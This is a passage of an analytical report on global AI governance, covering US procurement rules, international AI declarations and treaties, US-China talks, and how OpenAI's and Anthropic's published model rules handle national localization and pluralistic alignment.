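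Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Later that month, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had meanwhile drafted a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected to a revised draft, partly because of its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

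The GSA then removed most of that language. As Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause now requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Suppliers have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October. It overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The next day, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the Pentagon issued its own contract templates, which its branches may adapt, and a memo saying that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory.

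Nobody has defined "ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could label some content ideological and refuse to work with a company because of it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still try to coerce a supplier, but that the final clause leaves less room for this than the drafts did. Will (2026) quotes both in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

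The order is much milder than China's system. It covers only federal purchases and states that the government should hesitate to regulate private models. A company can still sell the public a model that breaks both principles. But a supplier might change its model for all its customers, much as some companies apply EU rules worldwide.

The order also shows how quickly a government's position can change. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order on AI that made advancing equity and civil rights one of its aims. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and six months later he called equity programmes a threat to reliable AI. Americans' own values can hardly have changed that much in 21 months. If diplomats had asked the US government about equity in AI at the start and end of that period, two elected presidents would have given them opposite answers.

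### Claims below the state

OMB's request about other governments' regulations covers any government except the federal one, so read literally, it applies to California as well as to the European Union and China. American states have elected legislatures, and their citizens could claim a right to set rules for AI on the same grounds as a nation's citizens.

Regional governments elsewhere are building their own systems. The Spanish region of Catalonia launched a language model in 2023, and the German state of Hesse launched a supercomputer. CNAS counted six new projects below the national level in the first half of 2026, as many as in the previous three years combined. They are in Bavaria, Tamil Nadu, Odisha, the Malaysian state of Sarawak and the South Korean city of Ulsan. Some of these governments probably want jobs or computing power more than self-expression. Catalonia has the clearest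 cultural case for its project, because commercial models already work well in Spanish but less well in Catalan.

Some communities that have no government of their own build AI. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked volunteers to record themselves reading Māori phrases and used the recordings to train speech recognition. It has refused to give the recordings to large technology companies because it says the data belongs to the people who speak the language. Huang makes the same argument about national data.

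Stilz accepts that groups within a state can make the same claim. She argues that if people support decolonisation because subject peoples could not affirm their institutions, they also have reason to support autonomy for indigenous peoples, and perhaps greater independence for Scotland or Quebec. The same problem arises for AI in India. *Sovereign AI* (2025) says that any definition of sovereign AI in India must recognise the country's "federal character and social pluralism".

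She also holds that a group too small or scattered to run a territory has no claim to govern itself, because laws on matters such as violence and property have to apply to everyone in a place. That reasoning is less convincing for chatbots, because neighbours can easily use models with different settings. A scattered minority such as Europe's Roma could therefore have its own model without a territory.

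Without the territorial limit, it is hard to say which groups can claim a model of their own. Catalonia itself contains the Aran valley, where people speak Aranese, a form of Occitan. If a Catalan model left them out, they would have the same complaint about it that Catalans have about Spanish models.

### Whom should an aggregation rule count?

A vote on a global specification could give equal weight to each government, person or community. That choice could decide, for example, whether developers must test their models equally thoroughly in every living language. If every community counts equally, the requirement would probably pass, because most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are small and their speakers would gain. If every person counts equally, it might fail, because most people speak a large language and would share the cost without much benefit. If governments decide, some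 would oppose it because they do not want to strengthen a minority's language.

Philosophers have defended more than one of these methods. Under the "all-affected principle", everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it, which favours counting individuals across borders. The principle leaves open whether their votes should be equal or weighted by how much the decision affects them. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, sees problems with it and, for climate policy, prefers an international authority approved by a qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples. Only governments that protect basic rights and respond to public opinion could give that approval. Citizens of states that refuse to cooperate would need special channels to express their views.

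Governments and their citizens sometimes disagree about common rules. In 1999 the US Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, although polls showed that most Americans supported it. Conversely, Britain's Parliament abolished hanging for murder in the 1960s, when most Britons wanted to keep it, and Britain later signed treaties that rule out its return. A government might similarly sign an AI specification requiring equal treatment of gay users even if most of its citizens disapproved of homosexuality. Whether that country counted as supporting the requirement would depend on whether support was measured by government or by public opinion.

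China would probably fail Stilz's test for approving a text on its people's behalf. Her solution would then be to ask Chinese citizens directly, perhaps through a survey. They might well support a clause requiring truthful answers about officials. But the government would have to permit the survey, and it also decides which models may operate in the country. A specification based on citizens' answers could therefore represent them better than one their government negotiated, and still have no effect on the chatbots they use.

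## How have states received common texts on AI?

Since 2021, governments have signed or refused a series of common texts on AI. Their decisions give some idea of how they would respond to a global specification, which no government has yet had to accept or refuse.

| Text | Legal force | Main content | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, November 2021 | Non-binding | Ethical principles, and no AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | All 193 member states adopted it; the US was not a member at the time |
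| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Non-binding | Concern about severe risks from the most capable models | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Two UN General Assembly resolutions, March and July 2024 | Non-binding | Trustworthy AI, and help for poorer countries | Both passed without a vote |
| Council of Europe AI convention, open for signature since September 2024 | Binding on states that ratify it | AI must respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Signatories include the EU, the US, Britain, Canada and Japan |
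| Paris statement, February 2025 | Non-binding | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 signatories, including China and India; the US and Britain refused |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, August 2025 | Creates two bodies that cannot make rules | Annual scientific reports, and meetings of governments | Passed by consensus; the US later voted against appointing the panel |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Non-binding | Wider access to AI | 90 countries and two organisations, including the US and China |
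| Agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Binding treaty | Creates an organisation in Shanghai | 38 founding members, including China and Russia |

The United States and China have both accepted several of these texts, but they have never accepted the same binding one. The US signed the Council of Europe's convention, and China founded the organisation in Shanghai.

### From UNESCO to Paris

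UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, produced one of the more specific non-binding texts. Its recommendation rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted the recommendation, although its police run some of the world's largest camera networks. The government can say that its police do not carry out "mass surveillance", and UNESCO has no court to rule otherwise.

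At Bletchley Park in England, governments agreed that "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and accepted that national approaches might differ. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further by agreeing to work on defining the point at which a model's risks become severe. China attended but did not sign.

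The US and China took the rare step of co-sponsoring each other's UN resolutions on AI in 2024. The US drafted the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China drafted the second, on helping poorer countries to build AI skills and infrastructure. Both cover only non-military AI.

The Council of Europe's convention is a flexible treaty. States that ratify it must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, but they largely choose how. They can apply its rules to private companies or address the risks those companies create through "other appropriate measures". They can exempt national security, and defence is outside its scope. The preamble mentions extending cooperation to other states that share the same values, a narrower ambition than a text for the whole world. The Biden administration signed the convention in September 2024, but the US has not ratified it.

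Five months after that signature, the US refused to sign a much weaker text, the Paris statement, which called for AI that is open, inclusive and ethical but imposed no obligations. Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

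### A UN panel that makes no rules

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue between governments (Digital Policy Alert, *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*). The panel summarises research once a year. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) records that the resolution passed by consensus, so even the US did not block it.

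In February 2026 the US demanded a recorded vote on the Assembly's appointment of the panel's 40 members. Its representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called both new bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the US. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* notes that American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China.

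Two countries abstained. One of them, Ukraine, supported the panel but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, citing his links to a state-owned bank. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk! compared the written statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Uruguay had spoken for that bloc at the UN in February, so a country can apparently call for human rights in its own name and still leave them out of a text that more than a hundred governments have to share.

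The governments had more in common on access to technology. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and regulation) first. Most other groups put safety first. A global specification for how models should behave would not supply the computing or training that many governments want most.

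The panel presented its first report in Geneva, and its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The US sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and growth. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, when its current mandate ends. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) concluded in September that governments and companies still disagreed about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them.

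### The New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the fourth AI summit from 16 to 21 February 2026, following those in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. It was the first in a developing country. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference, with about 300,000 visitors.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, led the American delegation. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). He argued that governance has to serve particular people and so "must be local". He defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people", and made clear that he meant American technology. He said that full self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country, so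 others should build on American chips and models through the American export programme.

IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) compares this use of "sovereignty" with two others at the same summit. India's government meant building AI at home, and President Macron of France meant independence from a few powerful companies. A joint text could therefore praise sovereignty without resolving these differences.

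Kratsios did not reject common rules altogether. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists a new programme in which NIST, the American standards agency, will help develop shared security standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). If companies worldwide adopted those standards, they would have something like a common specification for agents, with an American agency organising the work.

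The US then endorsed the declaration. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), required little of the US and included language that suited it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The signatories "take note of" or "recognize" several initiatives, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared library of testing tools, without promising to join or fund any of them. They agree to seek a shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty", a phrase that Washington and Beijing could both welcome. They also praise the wide adoption of AI, which suits American companies that sell it abroad. Brookings sees the endorsement as a possible sign that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

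News reports gave different totals for the signatories, mostly because countries kept joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February, 88 in all. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 within three days. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called all 91 "nations" in its headline, but the figure includes the two organisations. The 89 in MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) is either an error or a count taken between those dates. The ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

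The list includes Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Iran, and Cuba and the United States. It also includes Paraguay, which had opposed the appointments to the UN panel earlier that month. Pakistan, Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye are not on it, although a government may be missing only because it never got round to joining.

### What New Delhi left out

The declaration does not mention frontier AI. IAPS contrasts this with the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, which addressed it directly. The short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry and "appropriate policy frameworks". It does not mention catastrophic harm, testing before release or people losing control of a system.

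People at the summit did discuss what the declaration left out. Company leaders predicted human-level AI or early superintelligence within a few years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international body modelled on the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. Brakel complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of it reached the official outcome. Nolan adds that the declaration also avoided the concentration of computing power in a few countries and companies.

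Companies' own promises weakened as well. In Seoul, leading developers had promised to define intolerable risks and not to release a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. In New Delhi, they agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models better in neglected languages, which would help with the poor cultural fit described earlier. According to IAPS, however, several companies never published the safety plans they had pledged in Seoul.

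### China's proposals

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China (2025) submitted it again to a UN commission on science and technology two years later. It calls for AI to stay under human control, for testing according to risk, and for every country to have an equal right to develop AI whatever its social system. Its rule on sovereignty is that anyone supplying AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion abroad or interfere in another state's internal affairs or social order.

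This would let each government make the final decision on what a chatbot may tell people in its territory, as China already does for foreign services. It would also be awkward for Chinese developers, since a foreign government could cite the initiative when complaining about the slanted answers that CEIAS found.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisational part of China's plan, a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. China sent a small delegation to the New Delhi summit and its vice-minister did not mention WAICO there, perhaps because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year. On 16 July 2026, however, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in the presence of the UN Secretary-General.

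China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. The ministry's account includes aims and principles but no rules for models. Representatives of 29 countries signed at the ceremony, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more countries followed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

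By November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Yicai reported. The earlier figures of 29 and eight add up to 37, so the 38th is probably China itself, if the 29 were only the countries that signed alongside it. China became the first to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November. The ministry says the organisation will focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

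A state can join WAICO without choosing China over the United States. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led technology alliance, at its June summit in Washington and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. It had also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Signing all three is sensible for a country that wants chips, training and investment from anyone who offers them, but it reveals little about which AI rules the country would prefer.

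### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese presidents met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Most of the evidence about what they agreed comes from their governments' accounts.

Trump and Xi signed nothing on AI guardrails after meeting in Beijing in May (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). When they met again in Washington on 24 September, Xi urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The Chinese government wrote afterwards that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News,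 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and that Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both strongly interested in it, but he did not explain the term.

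The most specific claim came a day later from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

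The same two governments had made a firmer commitment two years earlier. In November 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima, both governments published accounts affirming that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was much narrower than the commitment Bessent described. It was also easier to make, because neither military seems to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

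### Do states sign only what is vague?

States seem to sign general, non-binding texts and resist specific or binding ones. New Delhi, Bletchley and the two UN resolutions fit this pattern well, as does China's absence from the Seoul statement, which was more specific than Bletchley's. But states have also rejected some general texts and signed some specific or binding ones.

States sometimes refuse texts that would hardly constrain them. The US rejected the Paris statement and opposed appointments to a UN panel that only summarises research, but endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in the same month as the panel vote. None of the three could have forced an American company to change a model. The US became more hostile to such texts because its president changed in 2025, but that does not explain why it treated New Delhi differently. A better explanation is that the panel and the UN's AI dialogue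 are standing bodies that might gain influence, whereas the declaration created nothing that its signatories could lose control of.

Other states have accepted binding commitments. The founders of WAICO signed a treaty, although they seem to have accepted membership of an organisation and not a set of rules for AI. The Council of Europe's signatories accepted duties concerning human rights but have plenty of freedom in how to carry them out. The clearest exception is the EU's AI Act, which is both specific and binding on companies in 27 countries. Those countries, however, already shared a parliament, a court and a market, which have no global equivalent.

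Governments have also agreed on specific points without making them binding. UNESCO's members ruled out social scoring. At their June 2026 summit in France, the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, adopted a declaration on protecting children online. Tanner and colleagues report that it covers adapting AI systems to the user's age, for instance by adjusting a chatbot's language for a child. That is close to a clause in a model specification. The seven governments probably accepted it because none of them wanted chatbots to treat children as adults.

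Governments seem to judge a text by what it would stop them from doing and who would gain the power to interpret it. Precision alone does not deter them, since a precise rule against something nobody wants to do can succeed, as the nuclear commitment did. It is harder to know how they would treat precise, binding rules for chatbots, because nobody has put such a text to a worldwide vote.

### From a principle to a rule

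According to Bessent, the American and Chinese leaders agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This does not show which rule either government would accept in a specification. A specification could require an officer to approve each target, let the system act on its own within an area an officer has marked out, or require only that the system stop when an officer tells it to. All three rules involve a human, but a military that needs to shoot down incoming missiles within seconds could accept the second or third and not the first.

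A signature is evidence of support for a rule only if supporters are more likely to sign than opponents. Suppose that half of all governments would accept a precise rule, and that a vague declaration on the same subject would be signed by 95 percent of those governments and 90 percent of the others. When a government signs, the probability that it accepts the rule rises from 50 percent to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51 percent. These numbers are invented, but signatures on the New Delhi Declaration must be similarly weak evidence, since the signatories include governments that disagree widely.

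Governments also sign for reasons unrelated to the text. They may want to please the host, attract investment or avoid being the only country that didn't sign. Foreign ministry officials often negotiate the declarations, but a different ministry would have to enforce a rule for chatbots at home.

With the same invented numbers, a refusal would be more informative, lowering the probability of support from 50 percent to about 33. But we can't learn much from even a refusal without knowing the reason for it. Britain and the United States both stayed out of the Paris statement. Britain complained that the text wasn't precise enough about global governance, but making it more precise would have made it even less acceptable to the United States.

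## Can one specification have fixed rules and national versions?

Governments that would never agree on every rule for chatbots might still accept a specification that fixes a few rules for everyone and leaves the rest to each country. OpenAI published a detailed design of this kind on 6 February 2026 in its policy on localization, which means changing a shared model's language, content or behaviour for one country. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) presents localization as a way to give governments sovereign AI when they cannot build a leading model themselves.

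The policy is part of a programme called OpenAI for Countries. At its launch, OpenAI (2025) offered governments help with data centres and a "customized ChatGPT" for their citizens. The company promised to coordinate with the US government and described its aim as spreading "democratic AI".

### What is fixed and what a country may change

The fixed core is what OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls red-line principles, which apply to every customer in every country. OpenAI will not let anyone use its models for severe harms, including genocide, torture, terrorism, child abuse, weapons of mass destruction, persecution and mass surveillance. It also rules out using them to manipulate or exclude people on a large scale or to erode participation in civic life, and commits to protecting users' privacy.

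OpenAI makes further promises for the products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to safety-critical information and be able to find out which important rules shape the answers. Localization cannot override the Spec's binding rules, including the one on objectivity. A national version of ChatGPT can therefore use the local dialect, local examples and a different tone, but localization "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".

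The exception is legal compliance. If local law forbids some content, ChatGPT may leave it out, but in each affected answer it must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also mark anything it adds.

OpenAI encourages customers who build their own services on its models, or run ChatGPT for an organisation, to keep these further promises but doesn't require it, though they must still follow its usage policies. This matters because of how the Spec ranks instructions. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system instructions come next, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's, and finally guidelines on matters such as style. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explains that objectivity is a user-level default, so a developer can override it with an explicit instruction. A ministry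 that builds its own chatbot counts as a developer and can therefore override this default.

OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. That is reasonable for an online shop, but not for a benefits office, which has no competitors.

The Model Spec has changed since the policy came out, most recently on 29 October 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions essentially the same. The explanation of the purpose of root rules now puts more emphasis on privacy and on obeying applicable laws. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

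*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) also reports a new default about following relevant social norms. This could allow more localization, since what counts as polite or suitable for a child differs between countries. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so even the red lines describe what OpenAI intends and cannot guarantee what a model will do.

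### One question, three answers

In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) gives the example of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content. Suppose someone there asks for the main arguments for and against same-sex marriage. The answers below are invented, but OpenAI's published rules seem to allow all of them.

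| Version | Possible answer | Must it explain what is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT where no such law applies | The main arguments on both sides, and a list of countries that allow same-sex marriage | Nothing is missing |
| ChatGPT localized for this country | The country's law and the arguments against, with a note that the answer omits arguments in favour because the law bans promoting them | Yes, in each affected answer |
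| A ministry's own chatbot built on an OpenAI model | The government's view alone, or a statement that the service only handles permits | OpenAI encourages this but doesn't require it |

The localized answer is honest about the omission, but it is no longer balanced, because the user reads only one side. OpenAI could restore some balance by leaving out both sides, but the user would then learn even less. The policy leaves this choice open. The note is still useful because people can learn from it that there is something to look for elsewhere, whereas researchers got no such hint from DeepSeek's "Content Exists Risk" message.

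Some laws would be harder to accommodate. A government might ban the explanatory note along with the content, as secret court orders sometimes do, which the policy doesn't address. Or it might forbid any mention of an opposition party before an election. The legal exception applies to OpenAI's promises about ChatGPT but not to the red lines, one of which protects civic participation. OpenAI should therefore presumably refuse, even if the government then blocks ChatGPT. But the Spec also has root rules against breaking the law, and under the Spec a model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict. A model that saw the case as such a conflict would do what the government wanted and not mention the party.

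The red lines would still apply to the ministry's chatbot. The ministry could not use it to find gay users and arrest them, at least if OpenAI regarded this as persecution. The ministry could probably use the chatbot to promote an official view, because the Spec has allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience while forbidding attempts to manipulate particular people or groups.

### The pilot in Estonia

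The only pilot that OpenAI names in the policy is in Estonian schools. The education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI adapted ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, into an app called AI Leap. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the app has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools. In May 2026 the education minister, Kristina Kallas, said that about half of the 20,000 students at that level were using it and that the rest would join over the summer, according to Fintech Baltic. Estonia is not tied to one supplier, as it is also working with Google (Shah, 2026, *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*).

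The adaptation covers the local curriculum and teaching methods. A school might want the app to ask for a pupil's first step in solving an equation before helping with the second, and no government is likely to object. History could be more difficult. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while Russia's government maintains that Estonia joined legally. Most historians elsewhere agree with the Estonian account, so an objective model could give it without any special instruction, but some Russian-speaking families in Estonia would still call it political.

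The pilot is therefore good evidence that a government and a foreign company can adapt a model together. It is much weaker evidence about the limits of localization, because Estonia does not seem to have asked for anything the fixed core would prevent. ChatGPT Edu is also a product for organisations, so OpenAI's extra promises to consumers apparently don't bind the organisations that run it.

### The version for the UAE government

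Semafor published its article on the same day that OpenAI published its policy. People familiar with the project told Albergotti that OpenAI was working with Abu Dhabi's G42 on a version of ChatGPT that would fit the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told him that this version was for the UAE government. OpenAI would make it by post-training an existing model. The public would keep the global ChatGPT, which would follow Emirati law and tell users when a restriction applied.

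Albergotti reports, citing one unnamed person who worked on the project, that the UAE hopes the chatbot will follow the monarchy's political line. This describes only what the UAE wanted, and OpenAI may have refused. But if the version is only for officials, following a political line would not necessarily break OpenAI's published rules, because the company's strictest promises on objectivity cover its consumer products.

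Since then, more of the news has been about where the models run than about what they answer. OpenAI's product notes for October and November 2026, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mention customers with "UAE inference residency", whose requests are processed on computers in the UAE. When GPT-6.1 Terra came out in October, these customers could not use it under that arrangement, so local processing can mean a longer wait for new models. OpenAI is keeping the older GPT-5.6 Terra available to them for now.

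Abu Dhabi also signed its four agreements with OpenAI in November. A senior official said the partnership had begun early in the year, according to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026). The timing fits the Semafor article, but this may be a different project. Neither OpenAI nor G42 seems to have announced that the specially tuned version is finished, and the political line remains unconfirmed.

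### Anthropic's approach

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude also combines fixed rules with defaults, but leaves more to the model's judgement. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as emphasising character and virtue. The constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions, including helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties and helping a group to seize illegitimate and extreme power. In other cases, Claude should weigh many considerations, including the rule of law. Where moral traditions disagree, Claude should favour terms that a wide range of people could accept.

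Claude should be even-handed about politics by default, though organisations that deploy it can adjust this. Whatever their instructions, it should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it doesn't explain why. The ministry's chatbot in the example would therefore have to tell users that it could not give arguments for same-sex marriage. This notice is less informative than ChatGPT's, but the requirement applies to every organisation that deploys Claude. The constitution has no separate procedure for national versions, so it is harder to predict how Claude would treat a restrictive local law.

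### Pluralistic alignment

Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for designing AI that serves people with different values. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms. Suppose that 60 percent of a country's people support the death penalty and 40 percent oppose it:

- A model with **Overton pluralism** gives the whole range of reasonable views in one answer, so every user sees the case for each side. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
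- A model with **steerable pluralism** answers from a particular perspective when someone asks it to, such as that of a Catholic opponent of the death penalty.
- A model with **distributional pluralism** gives different answers in the same proportions as the population. If a thousand people asked for its view, about 600 would get a supportive answer and 400 an opposing one.

Ordinary ChatGPT comes closest to the first form when it handles a controversial question objectively. National versions rely on the second, in which a government or company chooses the perspective. The third is useful for simulating a survey but odd in a chatbot, since each user would get one side roughly at random. Many tests of national values measure this third form, so a model can do badly on them and still serve a divided country well.

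Current models have trouble with all three. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training mostly made models' answers less like the spread of opinion in real populations. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) had more than 1,200 Americans judge how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. On average, the models adequately represented about 35 to 41 percent of the distinct viewpoints. An answer that looks balanced to the model's developer can evidently leave out most viewpoints, even within one country.

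In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen and colleagues trained models on a large collection of tasks with many valid answers, which made the models better at matching a range of responses and adapting to examples. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) connects a general model to smaller ones trained on the writing of particular communities. If a community is missing, a developer can add a small model for it without retraining the general model. Countries could in principle share a general model and each supply its own small one.

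A developer still has to decide what should stay fixed, which views are "reasonable" enough to include, and which perspectives a model should refuse to adopt.

### Who chooses the fixed core?

OpenAI's core already takes sides on contested questions. A government that imprisons people for gay relationships would say it is enforcing the law, while its critics would call this persecution. Objectivity is contested as well. A secular user may be satisfied with an answer that lists what several religions teach about sex before marriage, but a devout one may feel that listing God's command among opinions already rejects it. The five-country survey described earlier suggests this is a practical problem, since leading models' ordinary answers leaned secular.

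OpenAI accepts that these choices are "value-laden" and that intelligence alone is not enough to make them, but its staff still make them. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI also collects public comments, but Estonians and Emiratis have no vote. It has revised the Spec at least three times since October 2025 and could also change the red lines.

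OpenAI also has financial ties to some of the governments it must judge. Albergotti notes that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company backed by G42, had invested in OpenAI, and that Abu Dhabi might be important again as OpenAI sought another $50 billion. A body that decides whether a government's request amounts to political manipulation should preferably not be raising money from that government's funds, though these ties don't show that OpenAI has relaxed a rule for the UAE.

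OpenAI has at least published its rules, so outsiders can notice when it changes or breaks them. A ministry that adapts an open-weight model need not publish anything. An elected parliament would have a better claim to write its own country's rules, but no parliament can write rules for every country.

A government that dislikes the core can download an open-weight model and retrain it. OpenAI itself released two such models in August 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The government would have to accept a weaker model and find engineers to maintain it. The red lines therefore have less influence the closer the alternatives come to OpenAI's hosted models in quality. Albergotti points out that censored users can go elsewhere too, since some open-weight models are becoming small enough to run on a phone.

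### A narrower core

A fixed core limited to severe harm might win wider consent than OpenAI's. Almost every government already forbids its citizens to build biological weapons or make child abuse material, so governments would give up little by accepting a ban on AI help with either. They also have a direct interest in each other's compliance, because an engineered disease can cross borders. An AI's answer about marriage in one country rarely harms people in another. The core could leave rules about political and religious speech to each country.

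Even the narrow version would involve disputes. Some governments call peaceful opponents terrorists, so a ban on helping terrorists would need a definition they could not stretch to include peaceful opposition. Cybersecurity is also difficult because, as the argument over Fable 5 showed, the same help that lets a company find and repair a flaw in its software can let a criminal exploit it.

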